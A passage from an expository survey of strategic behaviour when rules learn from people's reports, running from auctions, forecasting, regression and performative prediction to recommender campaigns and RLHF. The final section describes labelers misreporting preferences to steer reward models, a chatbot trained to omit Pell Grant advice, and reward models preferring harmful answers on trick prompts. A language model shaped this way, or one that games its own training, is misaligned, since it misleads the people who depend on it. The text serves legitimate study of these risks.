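where $\delta$ is the importance she gives to the next round and $\theta_{t+1}$ depends on her report $r_i$. Strategyproofness guarantees only that honesty maximises the first term.

### Bidders who shape the next auction

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Sellers often add a *reserve price*, a minimum the winner must pay, and leave the item unsold if the highest bid is below it. Honest bidding is still best as long as the bidder cannot influence the reserve price. But in online advertising markets, the same companies bid in billions of auctions, and a seller can use each bidder's past bids to set a personal reserve price for that bidder.

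*Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions* (Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet, 2019) studies how a bidder can exploit a seller who uses her bids to set her reserve price. The seller picks the reserve price $r$ that maximises $r$ times the share of her bids that are at least $r$. Suppose her value for an item exceeds any amount $v \ge 0$ with probability $e^{-v}$. If she bids her true value, the seller maximises $re^{-r}$ and sets the reserve price at 1.

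She can lower this price by bidding more than the item is worth to her. When her value $v$ is below 1, she bids $e^{v-1}$, which is 0.37 for an item worth nothing to her and 0.61 for one worth 0.5. Any reserve price between 0.37 and 1 now gives the seller the same revenue, and a tiny further change in her bids makes 0.37 the seller's best choice. She loses money on some items but wins many that would have gone unsold. Against one honest opponent with a reserve price of 1, her average utility rises from 0.30 to about 0.43. The seller earns as much as before, because the extra sales make up for the lower price.

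Nedelec and colleagues also trained a small neural network to find profitable bidding strategies. The table shows how much more utility these strategies gave the bidder than honest bidding did. The *boosted* auction multiplies each bid by a factor specific to the bidder. The *Myerson* auction, which maximises revenue when bids are honest, uses each bidder's whole distribution of bids to determine the winner and the price.

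| Auction | 2 bidders | 3 bidders | 4 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price with personal reserve prices | +50% | +29% | +14% |
| Boosted second-price | +60% | +71% | +52% |
| Myerson | +113% | +87% | +67% |

The auction that would earn the most from honest bidders is also the one a strategic bidder can exploit most. Nedelec and colleagues see this as an argument for simpler, more transparent auctions. Their simulations favour the strategic bidder, though, because all the other bidders are honest and the seller immediately adjusts to her new bids. Her reserve price also depends on her bids alone, whereas a voter in a large electorate supplies only a small part of the training data.

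A similar problem arises when a learner combines experts' forecasts and gives more weight to experts who have been accurate. Suppose the learner reduces an expert's weight in proportion to the distance between her forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An expert who believes the probability is 60% expects a distance of 0.48 if she reports 60%, but only 0.40 if she reports 100%. She therefore expects to keep more weight by exaggerating.

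*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) presents algorithms that make honest forecasting the best strategy for experts who do not look far ahead. In the long run, these algorithms do about as well as the best single expert. On data from the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, they performed comparably to standard algorithms that experts can game. The paper also identifies an algorithm that makes honesty the best strategy for forward-looking experts, but the evidence for its accuracy comes from experiments.

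### Slanted examples

People can also influence a rule by supplying the examples it is learned from. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, describe a search company that pays people to score how well web pages answer queries, then trains its ranking on the scores. For the query "Jaguar", an animal lover might give the car maker's website an unfairly low score, and a car enthusiast might respond with an unfairly high one. They also cite the fashion company Zara, which predicted demand partly from store managers' requests. Researchers who studied the system believed managers often asked for more stock than they needed when they expected a shortage.

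The way the learner measures errors determines whether someone can gain by misreporting an example. Suppose a delivery company assigns parcels to three depots in proportion to the number of vans each has. The depots have 1, 2 and 2 vans and can handle 300, 400 and 200 parcels. Each depot reports its capacity and wants an assignment as close as possible to its true capacity. The learner chooses the number of parcels per van, $w$.

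If the learner minimises the sum of squared errors, $w$ is about 167, so the one-van depot gets 167 parcels. That depot can raise $w$ to 300 and get exactly what it wants by claiming a capacity of 1,500. The other two depots then get 600 parcels each, far more than they can handle. If the learner minimises the sum of absolute errors instead, $w$ is 200. The one-van depot still gets less than it wants, but no false claim helps, because a higher claim changes nothing and a low enough claim reduces $w$.

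Under squared error, a report has more pull the further it is from the prediction. Under absolute error, as with the median, all that matters is whether the report is above or below the prediction. Dekel and colleagues prove that minimising absolute error is strategyproof, even for groups, if each person cares about the prediction for a single case. Whenever a group's false reports change the learned function, at least one of the liars gets a worse prediction for her own case. The proof requires that the learner can choose any mixture of two functions available to it, and that it breaks ties in a fixed way. They also prove that squared error, like any error measure that grows more than proportionally with distance, gives somebody a reason to lie for some true values, unless the learner can fit every example exactly.

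The guarantee for absolute error fails when people care about several cases. Suppose three raters each score three different web pages, and the learner must give all nine pages the same score. Two raters each have true scores of 2, 2 and 8, and the third has true scores of 8, 8 and 8. The median of the nine scores is 8. One of the first two raters can report 2 for her third page, which lowers the median to 2. Her total error falls from 12 to 6, while the total for all three raters rises from 24 to 30.

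Payments can solve most of this problem. Dekel and colleagues show that if each rater pays according to the errors the learned function causes for the others, then with high probability nobody can gain more than a small amount by lying. Both this amount and the probability of a larger gain shrink as the training set grows. For some simple classes of function, they also found a method that needs no payments. It is approximately strategyproof, and its total error is at most three times the lowest possible. No such method can guarantee a better ratio, and they give strong evidence that none exists for richer classes.

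Panel members can slant their verdicts in the same way when they supply examples for a voting rule. Suppose three members name the winners of many three-candidate elections, and the learner fits a scoring rule with 1 point for first place, $s$ for second and 0 for last. The members judge by $s$ values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and each wants the learned $s$ to be as close as possible to her own. If the learner averages its estimates of the members' values, $s$ is about 0.37. B then wins the five-voter election from the first section, which requires $s$ to be above 1/3. If the member with a value of 0.2 instead names the plurality winner every time, her estimated value drops to 0, the average falls to 0.3, and A wins.

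The learner could instead choose the $s$ that contradicts the fewest verdicts. If the values of $s$ at which the elections change winner are evenly spread, that $s$ is the median, 0.4. The member who wants 0.2 cannot lower it, because the other two outvote her on every election whose winner changes below 0.4.

These guarantees assume that people can misreport only the answers in the examples. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) notes that most research treats the inputs as public information. This is reasonable if a panel judges invented profiles, but when a designer trains on past elections, the inputs are ballots that voters may have falsified.

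### Stable and optimal rules

So far, we have assumed that people change the data only once. If a designer keeps retraining, each rule affects the reports used to train the next one. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) describe a bank that charges a higher interest rate to borrowers it expects to default. The higher rate makes default more likely, so the prediction helps bring about the result. They call such predictions *performative*.

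Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data when the designer uses a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's loss on a data point $z$. Retraining finds the best model for the data that the last one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself:

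$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big], \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A stable model is the best one for a fixed set of data, whereas finding an optimal model also requires accounting for how changing the model would change the data.

An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows how the two can differ. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability $q$ that an event will happen, and the forecast changes the true probability to $0.7 + 0.2(q - 0.5)$. A forecaster who starts at 0.7 and keeps retraining publishes 0.74, then 0.748, and settles at 0.75, where the forecast equals the true probability. This stable forecast has an expected squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 0.83 overstates the true probability, which is then about 0.77,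 but has a lower expected error of 0.183 because it makes the event more likely and so easier to predict.

Retraining does not always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most the data distribution can move, in *earth mover's distance*, when the parameters change by one unit. This distance is the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The number $\gamma$ is the lowest curvature of the loss, and a more curved loss has a minimum that moves less when the data change. The number $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so a ratio of 0.5 at least halves the distance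 each round.

If the condition fails, or if the loss lacks curvature or smoothness, retraining may never converge, and a stable point may not even exist. For example, suppose the result is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 1/2, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the data, the distance between stable and optimal points is at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$. A weaker response to the model (a smaller $\varepsilon$) makes retraining more likely to converge and reduces the extra loss from stopping at the stable point.

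Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on credit records of 18,357 people. Simulated applicants responded to the lending model by changing three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to converge when they responded strongly. Updating the model by one small step per round, instead of fully refitting it, also converged when responses were weak. None of the tested settings met the theoretical condition for that method, so the conditions can be stricter than a particular problem requires. The applicants' behaviour came from a formula, so the test gives no evidence about how strongly real applicants respond.

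The distinction also applies to training a voting rule against simulated strategic voters. A designer who moves first and anticipates the voters' response seeks a rule that is performatively optimal for a loss based on true welfare, while one who repeatedly adjusts the rule to the latest ballots seeks a stable rule.

### Exaggerating against an average

An averaging rule shows what retraining can do to a collective decision. Suppose a group sets a budget every year at the average of its members' reports. Person $i$ has a true ideal point $t_i$ and, after last year's decision $\theta$, reports

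$$r_i = t_i + e_i\,(t_i - \theta)$$

The number $e_i$ measures how strongly she exaggerates. If $e_i$ is 0, she reports honestly. If it is 0.5 and last year's budget was 10 below her ideal, she reports 5 more than that ideal. This is a rule of thumb, but her best report would also depend on what the others do.

If everyone has the same $e$ and the average of the true ideal points is $T$, the next decision is $T + e(T - \theta)$. Each year therefore multiplies the distance from $T$ by $e$ and reverses its direction. With $T = 40$ and a first budget of 30, the decisions are:

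| Year | $e = 0.5$ | $e = 1$ | $e = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 41.25 | 50 | 73.75 |

The decisions settle at 40 when $e$ is 0.5, alternate forever when it is 1, and swing more and more widely when it is 1.5. This matches the condition from Perdomo and colleagues. Averaging minimises squared error, for which $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal. The reports shift by $e$ for every unit the decision shifts, so retraining converges when $e$ is below 1.

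Even when the decisions settle at the honest average, the reports remain false. If the ideal points are 30, 40 and 50 and $e$ is 0.5, people end up reporting 25, 40 and 55. The errors cancel in the average, but anyone who uses the reports to measure disagreement will overestimate it by 50%.

If people exaggerate by different amounts, the errors no longer cancel. Setting the next decision equal to the last one gives the stable point

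$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \frac{\sum_i (1+e_i)\,t_i}{\sum_i (1+e_i)}$$

so each person's ideal point has a weight of $1 + e_i$. Suppose the people who want 30 and 40 are honest and the one who wants 50 has an $e_i$ of 1.5. Her weight is 2.5, the others' weights are 1, and the budget settles at 43.3 instead of 40. Retraining converges although her own $e_i$ is above 1, because only the average of the $e_i$ has to be below 1. If the other two start exaggerating just as much, the weights become equal again and nobody has an advantage, but the decisions no longer settle.

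Seeking the performatively optimal decision would make this worse if the designer measures the loss against the reports. The gap between person $i$'s report and the decision is $(1+e_i)(t_i - \theta)$, so minimising the average squared gap gives each person a weight of $(1+e_i)^2$, and the budget would be 46.4. Moving towards the exaggerator makes her report less extreme, which lowers the measured error but takes the decision further from what the group wants. To find the best decision for the group, the designer would need to know people's true ideal points or how much each person exaggerates.

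The designer can stop the swings by moving only part of the way to each new average. If everyone's $e$ is 1.5 and the designer moves halfway, the budget goes from 30 to 42.5, then 39.4, then 40.2. The decisions settle, but the stable point is unchanged, so exaggerators keep their extra influence.

*Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) finds the same effect when several organisations jointly train a model on their own data. In each round, every participant adjusts the model in the direction that reduces its own error. If the goal is to estimate the average of all participants' means, a participant that multiplies its adjustments by $a$ gets $a$ times the weight of an honest one. With three participants and $a = 2.5$, its distance from the final estimate shrinks by a third, just as the exaggerator's distance from the budget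 falls from 10 to 6.7, but the average error across all participants rises.

To discourage this, they designed payments between participants that need no central organiser. The payments keep the total gain from manipulation finite even over an unlimited number of rounds, and the joint model still converges to the right answer. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on the gain in each round, because gains within that limit could add up without end. But the total gain could still be large, and many groups cannot use payments in their decisions.

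### Accurate predictions and bad outcomes

In the averaging example, each person reacts only to the last decision, but people may also react to what they expect others to do. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies a group that can prevent a disaster if enough members cooperate. Members give something up by cooperating, but the expected loss from a disaster is larger. A forecaster publishes a prediction of who will cooperate, and people who trust it cooperate only if the group would be exactly one person short without them.

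Suppose the group has ten people and needs seven cooperators. If the forecast is that seven particular people will cooperate, each of them sees that the other six are not enough and cooperates, while the remaining three see that seven are enough and do nothing. The forecast comes true and the group avoids the disaster. But if the forecast is that nobody will cooperate, nobody does, because one person alone could not make the difference. Both forecasts are stable and perfectly accurate.

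Retraining usually leads to the bad outcome, in which nobody cooperates. If eight people are forecast to cooperate, each of them expects the seven others to be enough and stays out, as does everyone else. If five are forecast to cooperate, everyone expects the group to fall short and stays out. When the first forecast for each person is a coin toss and every later forecast repeats what people last did, the group succeeds only if the first forecast has exactly seven people cooperating, a 12% chance. Góis and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind for groups in which everyone's choice affects everyone else and all trust the forecast.

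In this example, even a performatively optimal forecast would not help if the loss measures only accuracy, because the forecast of failure is as accurate as the forecast of success. The designer has to include welfare in the objective. Góis and colleagues did this using a model of how people respond to forecasts and lose trust after inaccurate ones. In their simulations, this raised welfare but made the forecasts somewhat less accurate. The method depends on knowing how people respond, and the paper acknowledges that publishing forecasts the designer expects to be wrong raises an ethical problem.

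### When people respond imperfectly

Many models of strategic behaviour assume that people know the rule exactly and always choose their best response. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that this assumption poorly describes people facing a yes-or-no decision. If a lender requires a credit score of 620, perfectly informed applicants just below that score would raise it to exactly 620, so scores should bunch there and leave a gap just below. In data from 2003, when many lenders used this threshold for their best loans, the distribution was smooth. Applicants may have found their scores hard to control, and lenders may have used other information too, but in either case the simple model does not fit.

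The assumption also affects whether a threshold is stable. Suppose a bank sets its threshold above the level that honest data would justify, and all applicants are perfect strategists. Those slightly below the threshold raise their scores to meet it, which leaves nobody just below it. The bank has no reason to lower the threshold, because it would gain no new applicants.

Now suppose a few applicants never change their scores. They are the only people left in the gap, and most are creditworthy, so the bank lowers the threshold when it retrains. Strategic applicants then aim for the lower threshold. More people who are likely to default get in, which gives the bank a reason to raise the threshold again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that with any mixture of perfect strategists and people who never respond, no stable threshold exists and retraining keeps moving the threshold back and forth.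 In their simulation of 100,000 people, the swings were large even when almost everyone was strategic.

Small errors in people's responses can restore stability. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which each person aims at a slightly wrong threshold. The distribution of scores then changes smoothly as the threshold moves, and at least one threshold is locally stable, meaning the bank has no reason to make a small change to it. This remains true when some people never respond. However, retraining could still fail to reach a locally stable threshold.

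People who never respond have the opposite effect on the averaging rule. Their $e_i$ is 0, so they lower the average exaggeration and help the decisions settle. The effects differ because an average changes gradually, while a yes-or-no decision can change abruptly. The result of a single-winner election also changes abruptly, so the threshold example is probably the better guide to how retraining would affect elections.

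Planning for perfect strategists can also do harm. Jagadeesan and colleagues compared models in which nobody spends more on raising a score than approval is worth and nobody loses approval when the threshold falls. Under mild conditions, the optimal threshold against perfect strategists is at least as high as under any of the other models. A bank that wrongly expects perfect strategists may therefore set its threshold too high, make more mistakes than necessary, and force creditworthy applicants to spend more to get a loan.

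## How people behave when a rule learns from them

Most of the strategic behaviour described so far came from formulas and trained networks. Real people may not know that a system learns from them, or may not care. The evidence on how they behave comes mainly from recommendation systems and economic games, not elections.

### Teaching a music recommender

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player to test whether people change their behaviour to influence later recommendations. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657 after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip them.

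At the start, the researchers told a random half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the rest that the study was about what music people in general like. Before the second session, they randomly gave each participant one of three messages. The first said that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and the second said the same about how long they listened to each song. The third only asked them to behave as they would on a service like Spotify. The player in fact picked every song at random, so differences between the groups could not come from the songs.

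The messages changed how many songs people rated. Participants who read that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who read that listening time mattered. Participants given no information rated about three fewer than the first group and three more than the second. The message about listening time did not significantly change average listening time, and there was only weak evidence that it made people vary their listening time more from song to song.

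Expecting recommendations also raised the number of likes and dislikes by 3.6 and the number of songs skipped within five seconds by 3.0. People who expected recommendations spent less time on each song, as if giving up some enjoyment to provide more feedback. They acted as if $\delta$, the importance of the next round in the formula at the start of the previous section, had gone up.

Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that the message about likes had the most effect on participants who expected recommendations. If people rate songs to improve their own recommendations, those participants should have responded most. Cen and colleagues suggest that participants brought habits and beliefs from real platforms. People may also help an algorithm once they know how it learns, whether or not they benefit.

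Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause, because the message about listening time reduced likes without mentioning them, and because each person saw only one description of the study's purpose. Expecting recommendations also added 4.7 ratings for frequent users of music services, who probably value good recommendations more, and 1.5 for the others. The experiment is strong evidence that people act on their beliefs about a learning system, and somewhat weaker evidence that they do so for their own benefit.

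In a survey afterwards, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed their behaviour between sessions, though some may only have been getting used to the player. Participants also answered a question about whether they ever "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it on other platforms. ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions and on average classed 47% as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. The 47% is a rough figure because its standard deviation was 19 percentage points and the question's examples may have prompted people to say yes.

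The answers show that "misreport" is an ambiguous term here. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk music, which misrepresented their opinion of the song but accurately conveyed their interest in the genre. Others leave songs they enjoy unrated so that similar ones don't fill their feed. These listeners want the recommender to succeed, whereas a voter who misreports usually gets the outcome she wants at somebody else's expense.

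Even helpful misreports can mislead a designer. Suppose a platform tries a new algorithm and the number of likes rises. Users may prefer the new recommendations, or they may be clicking more to change what they are shown. Ballots cast under one voting rule can also be a poor guide to what people would report under another.

### Training a rule to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a rule for sharing money, using a model of how people behave and vote. In their investment game, one of four players receives 10 coins each round, and the other three all receive the same number, which is 10 or fewer. Everyone decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players.

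The table compares three standard rules. The payouts are for a game in which the three poorer players have 2 coins each and everyone contributes all their coins, so there are 25.6 coins to divide.

| Rule | Divides the fund | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets | How real players responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 6.4 | 6.4 | Contributions fell over time |
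| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 16 | 3.2 | Contributions rose |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of one's own coins contributed | 6.4 | 6.4 | Poorer players gave more over time, the richer player did not |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player does better by contributing nothing and keeping her 10 coins. This leaves little to share, so the poorer players get only 3.2 coins each, even though the rule looks generous.

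Koster and colleagues looked for a more popular rule in five steps:

1. They collected data from about 4,000 people who played early versions of the game.
2. They trained networks to imitate these people by predicting each player's next contribution from everyone's coins, contributions and payouts so far.
3. They modelled how people vote between two rules. Votes depended most on a player's payout relative to the coins she started with. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are her total relative payouts under rules A and B, a simulated player votes for A with probability

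$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4\,(p_A-p_B)}}$$

4. They used reinforcement learning to train a rule that wins as many simulated votes as possible. Its opponent was the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other standard rules and mixtures of them in a simulated tournament.
5. They tested the rule on new people, added the new data and repeated the process.

In the final tests, each group played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the rule they wanted to play under again.

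| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained with self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The human referees were 61 former players who trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They were reluctant to pay the richer player as little as the learned rule did, and they rewarded the poorer players less than it did for contributing.

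The learned rule paid people roughly according to the share of their own coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. When all players had the same number of coins, it gave extra rewards for contributing. *Deep mechanism design* (2025), a later account of this research, suggests that this helped players learn sooner that contributing paid off.

Koster and colleagues trained the fourth rival in the same way, except that they assumed best responses. The simulated players adjusted their contributions to maximise their own immediate payoff. The rule learned to pay mostly the three poorer players. When real people played under it, the richer players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less. When all players had equal coins, the two rules were about equally popular. This was only one model of self-interest, but the result suggests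 a risk in training a voting rule against strategy networks that nobody has compared with real voters.

Imitating people did not make the predictions fully reliable either. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), a preprint of the same study, reports the votes for each distribution of coins. When the poorer players had 2 coins each, the simulated players gave the learned rule 51.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, while real players gave it 43.5%.

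### Contributions and votes

A player who contributes less because the rule rewards her poorly is responding to the rule, but she isn't misreporting a preference. She keeps the coins she holds back, and she has no true contribution to hide. A ballot, by contrast, affects a voter only through the result, and the designer needs it to learn what the voter wants.

The players had no reason to vote against the rule they preferred. Each rule's chance of being used in the last rounds equalled its share of the four votes, so voting for the preferred rule always raised its chance by 25 percentage points. This is the drawn-ballot lottery from the first section, with the two rules as candidates.

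Players also had little reason to use their votes or contributions to influence later versions of the rule, because the rule stayed fixed while they played and exclusion lists kept them from taking part again. A city that retrained a rule on its residents' votes every year would lose this protection.

### When the majority trains the rule

A rule trained to win votes may neglect people whose votes aren't needed to win. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that it is less acute in their game because, as in real income distributions, the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. They also suggest adding protection for minorities to the training objective, much as laws protect minorities in a democracy. In their view, the method should only propose policies, and elected representatives should decide whether to adopt them.

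The first reply is a better defence of the game than of the method, because the same training could favour the rich in a group with three rich players and one poor one. In the original game, the richer player's vote gave her little protection, because the poorer players had three of the four votes and an extra coin raises the relative payout of someone who started with 2 coins five times as much as that of someone who started with 10. She was protected by her ability to stop contributing, and a poor minority would have much less to withhold.

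The designer also cannot count on voters to look after the minority. In their preprint, Koster and colleagues compared votes with questionnaire answers and found that the best predictor of a player's vote was which rule she thought would make her personally better off.

Adding protection for minorities could work, but someone would have to decide how much to add. Koster and colleagues present their method as a way to spare researchers from choosing the objective, but with this addition researchers would again be making part of that choice.

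### Boosting content for other people

People sometimes misreport to help others. On TikTok, users have organised campaigns to like and share work by creators they believe the platform suppresses. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) studies when such a campaign improves recommendations. In its model, the platform predicts each user's tastes partly from those of others. It finds patterns in the table of everyone's ratings and keeps only the strong ones, measuring a pattern's strength by its *singular value*. If $p$ people each rate the same item 1, and neither they nor the item have any other ratings, the resulting pattern has a singular value of $\sqrt{p}$.

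Suppose 400 readers each have one favourite among four popular books, with 100 readers per book, and nine other readers like only a niche book. Each reader rates her favourite 1 and all other books 0. Each popular book has a pattern of strength 10, and the niche book has one of strength 3. If the platform drops patterns of strength 4 or less, it recommends popular books to everybody. Total welfare, the sum of people's true ratings of the books recommended to them, is 400, and the nine get nothing they like.

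Now suppose that ten fans of each popular book also give the niche book a false rating:

| False rating by the 40 readers | What the platform recommends | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Popular books to everyone | 400 |
| 0.9 | Each reader's true favourite | 409 |
| 1.1 | The niche book to its nine fans and to the 40 who boosted it | 369 |

A rating of 0.9 makes the niche pattern strong enough to keep, while each of the 40 still rates her real favourite higher. A rating of 0.2 is too low to have this effect. At 1.1, the platform misclassifies the 40 as fans of the niche book.

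Fedorova and colleagues prove that such a campaign raises welfare without giving anyone a worse recommendation if the false rating $\eta$ is below every majority user's rating of her favourite and

$$\alpha^2 < \min\{\sigma^2,\; \eta^2 c + q\} - \eta A\sqrt{k}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the platform's cutoff, $\sigma$ the strength of the weakest majority pattern, $c$ the number of participants and $k$ the number of popular items. The term $q$ is the sum of the squared ratings from the niche item's real fans, and $A$ is the highest total rating that the participants give any one popular item. The proof assumes that the niche item's fans like nothing else, that nobody else likes the niche item, and that the item's pattern is below the cutoff before the campaign.

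In the example, the condition holds for false ratings between about 0.74 and 1, although any rating above about 0.45 would work. Campaigns are easier to guarantee when participants have varied tastes, because $A$ is then small. Fedorova and colleagues give an algorithm for finding a suitable rating, but it requires the platform's cutoff and details of everyone's tastes, which real users would have to estimate.

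A successful campaign can also benefit the platform it protests against. Recommendations become more accurate, and a platform that profits from engagement gains from the extra activity. In the example, the 40 false ratings of 0.9 add 36 points of engagement, although none of the readers who gave them wants the book.

To test the idea on less tidy preferences, Fedorova and colleagues trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books using data from 85,238 users of the website Goodreads. For each user, they gave the model four books, two of which the user had added to their shelf, and the model picked two. It picked at least one correctly 98.8% of the time, but often passed over less popular books.

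They then simulated a campaign for ten little-known authors. They selected 80% of the users whose correct recommendations included a bestseller, added one new and one older book by these authors to each selected user's data, and retrained the model. Among test users who really had one of the new books on their shelf, the model recommended it in 47 of 149 cases before the campaign and 145 after. The share of users for whom at least one recommendation was right fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

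This is a large improvement, but it required most mainstream readers to participate. The accuracy figure is also a weak check for side effects. The wrong options were random books, which would rarely include a campaign book, so the test would seldom reveal whether the model had started recommending campaign books to people who didn't want them.

Some people act this way without being part of a campaign. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 platform users in the United States, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others see. Most of those who had interacted wanted to promote creators or sources they liked or supported. Several who had avoided content were trying not to spread something harmful. The survey is small and relies on people's own accounts.

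The case that misreporting can help is strongest for recommendations, because the platform can give each person something different. The nine readers get their niche book and nobody else loses a favourite. An election has only one winner, so if a campaign elects a minority's candidate, the majority's candidate loses. A misreport can still raise total welfare in an election, as the first section showed, but it usually leaves somebody worse off.

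### Elections that nobody has run

The three studies put people in very different positions:

| | Music listeners | Investment players | Campaign participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they knew | Which signals the algorithm supposedly used | Only what they learned from playing under the rule | In the theory, the cutoff and details of everyone's tastes |
| What they could change | Likes, skips and listening time | Contributions and one vote | Their ratings of niche items |
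| What they stood to gain | Better recommendations for themselves | Money | Better recommendations for others |

Voters under a learned rule would differ from all three groups. They would share a single outcome, so one person's gain could be another's loss, and each would supply only part of the data that trains the rule. A music listener can expect her likes to change her own recommendations, but a voter among thousands might reasonably decide that trying to shape next year's rule isn't worth the effort, unless she belongs to an organised group.

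None of the studies tests repeated elections in which the ballots retrain the rule. The music player did not learn from its listeners, and the players in the investment study faced a fixed rule. Fedorova and colleagues retrained their recommender on strategic data, but a program wrote the false entries and no users responded to the new recommendations.

Researchers could run such an election in a laboratory and pay each participant according to which candidate wins. They would then know each participant's true preferences and could recognise a false ballot. Some groups would vote repeatedly under a rule that learns from their ballots. Other groups would vote under the same sequence of rules, knowing that their ballots had no influence on it. Any extra false ballots in the first groups would measure how much people misreport to shape the rule rather than to win the current election.

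## Strategic labelers in the training of language models

Companies that train language models show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the replies to adjust the model. These people, called labelers, may be full-time staff, contractors or the model's users. They often disagree, but everyone gets the same model, so the training has to combine their preferences, much as an election combines votes.

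### A reward model as a Borda count

The usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), has three steps:

1. Labelers compare pairs of outputs.
2. The developer fits a *reward model*, a network that scores outputs, so that higher-scoring outputs tend to win the comparisons.
3. The developer trains the language model to produce outputs with high scores.

Step 2 commonly relies on the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula. If $u(a)$ is the reward of output $a$, a labeler prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

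$$\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

The formula gives an output a 50% chance of being preferred to another with equal reward, and a 73% chance if its reward is higher by 1. It describes one set of preferences with some random noise. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the case where the labels also depend on information the reward model isn't given, such as who the labeler is. They prove that the model then ranks outputs by their Borda count, which here means an output's average win rate against the others.

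Suppose the five voters from the first section are labelers who compare every pair of the answers A, B and C. A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 70% and C 20%. These win rates are the Borda scores of 6, 7 and 2 divided by ten. With A's reward set at 0, the best fit gives B about 0.30 and C about −1.24, so the trained model answers B. The rewards rank the answers in the same order as the Borda scores because, at the best fit, the formula's predicted win rate for each answer equals its actual win rate, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate.

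The theorem assumes that labelers compare all pairs equally often, that data are unlimited, and that the reward model can give any output any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. Still, An and Du point out that developers who mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences end up using a particular voting rule.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 0.1 units of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 1 unit. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.12, but responses that mention it lose 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

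More labels would not help, because a comparison records which answer somebody prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. The reward model gets the order right if people's disagreements behave like independent random noise with the same spread for every output. The Pell Grant example fails this condition because the grant matters far more to some people than to others.

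As a partial remedy, they trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each response, then judged responses cautiously, by the bottom of that range. Their data mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time, and the best cautious version did so 13.4% of the time. The labels conflicted, but the experiment did not test dishonest ones. A cautious score could even help a strategic minority, since a few labelers who always reject a type of answer can lower the bottom of its range.

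The Borda result also means that labelers can gain by misreporting, as an A-supporter did in the first section by ranking C above B. Siththaranjan and colleagues inferred this incentive from known results about Borda elections and did not test it on labelers.

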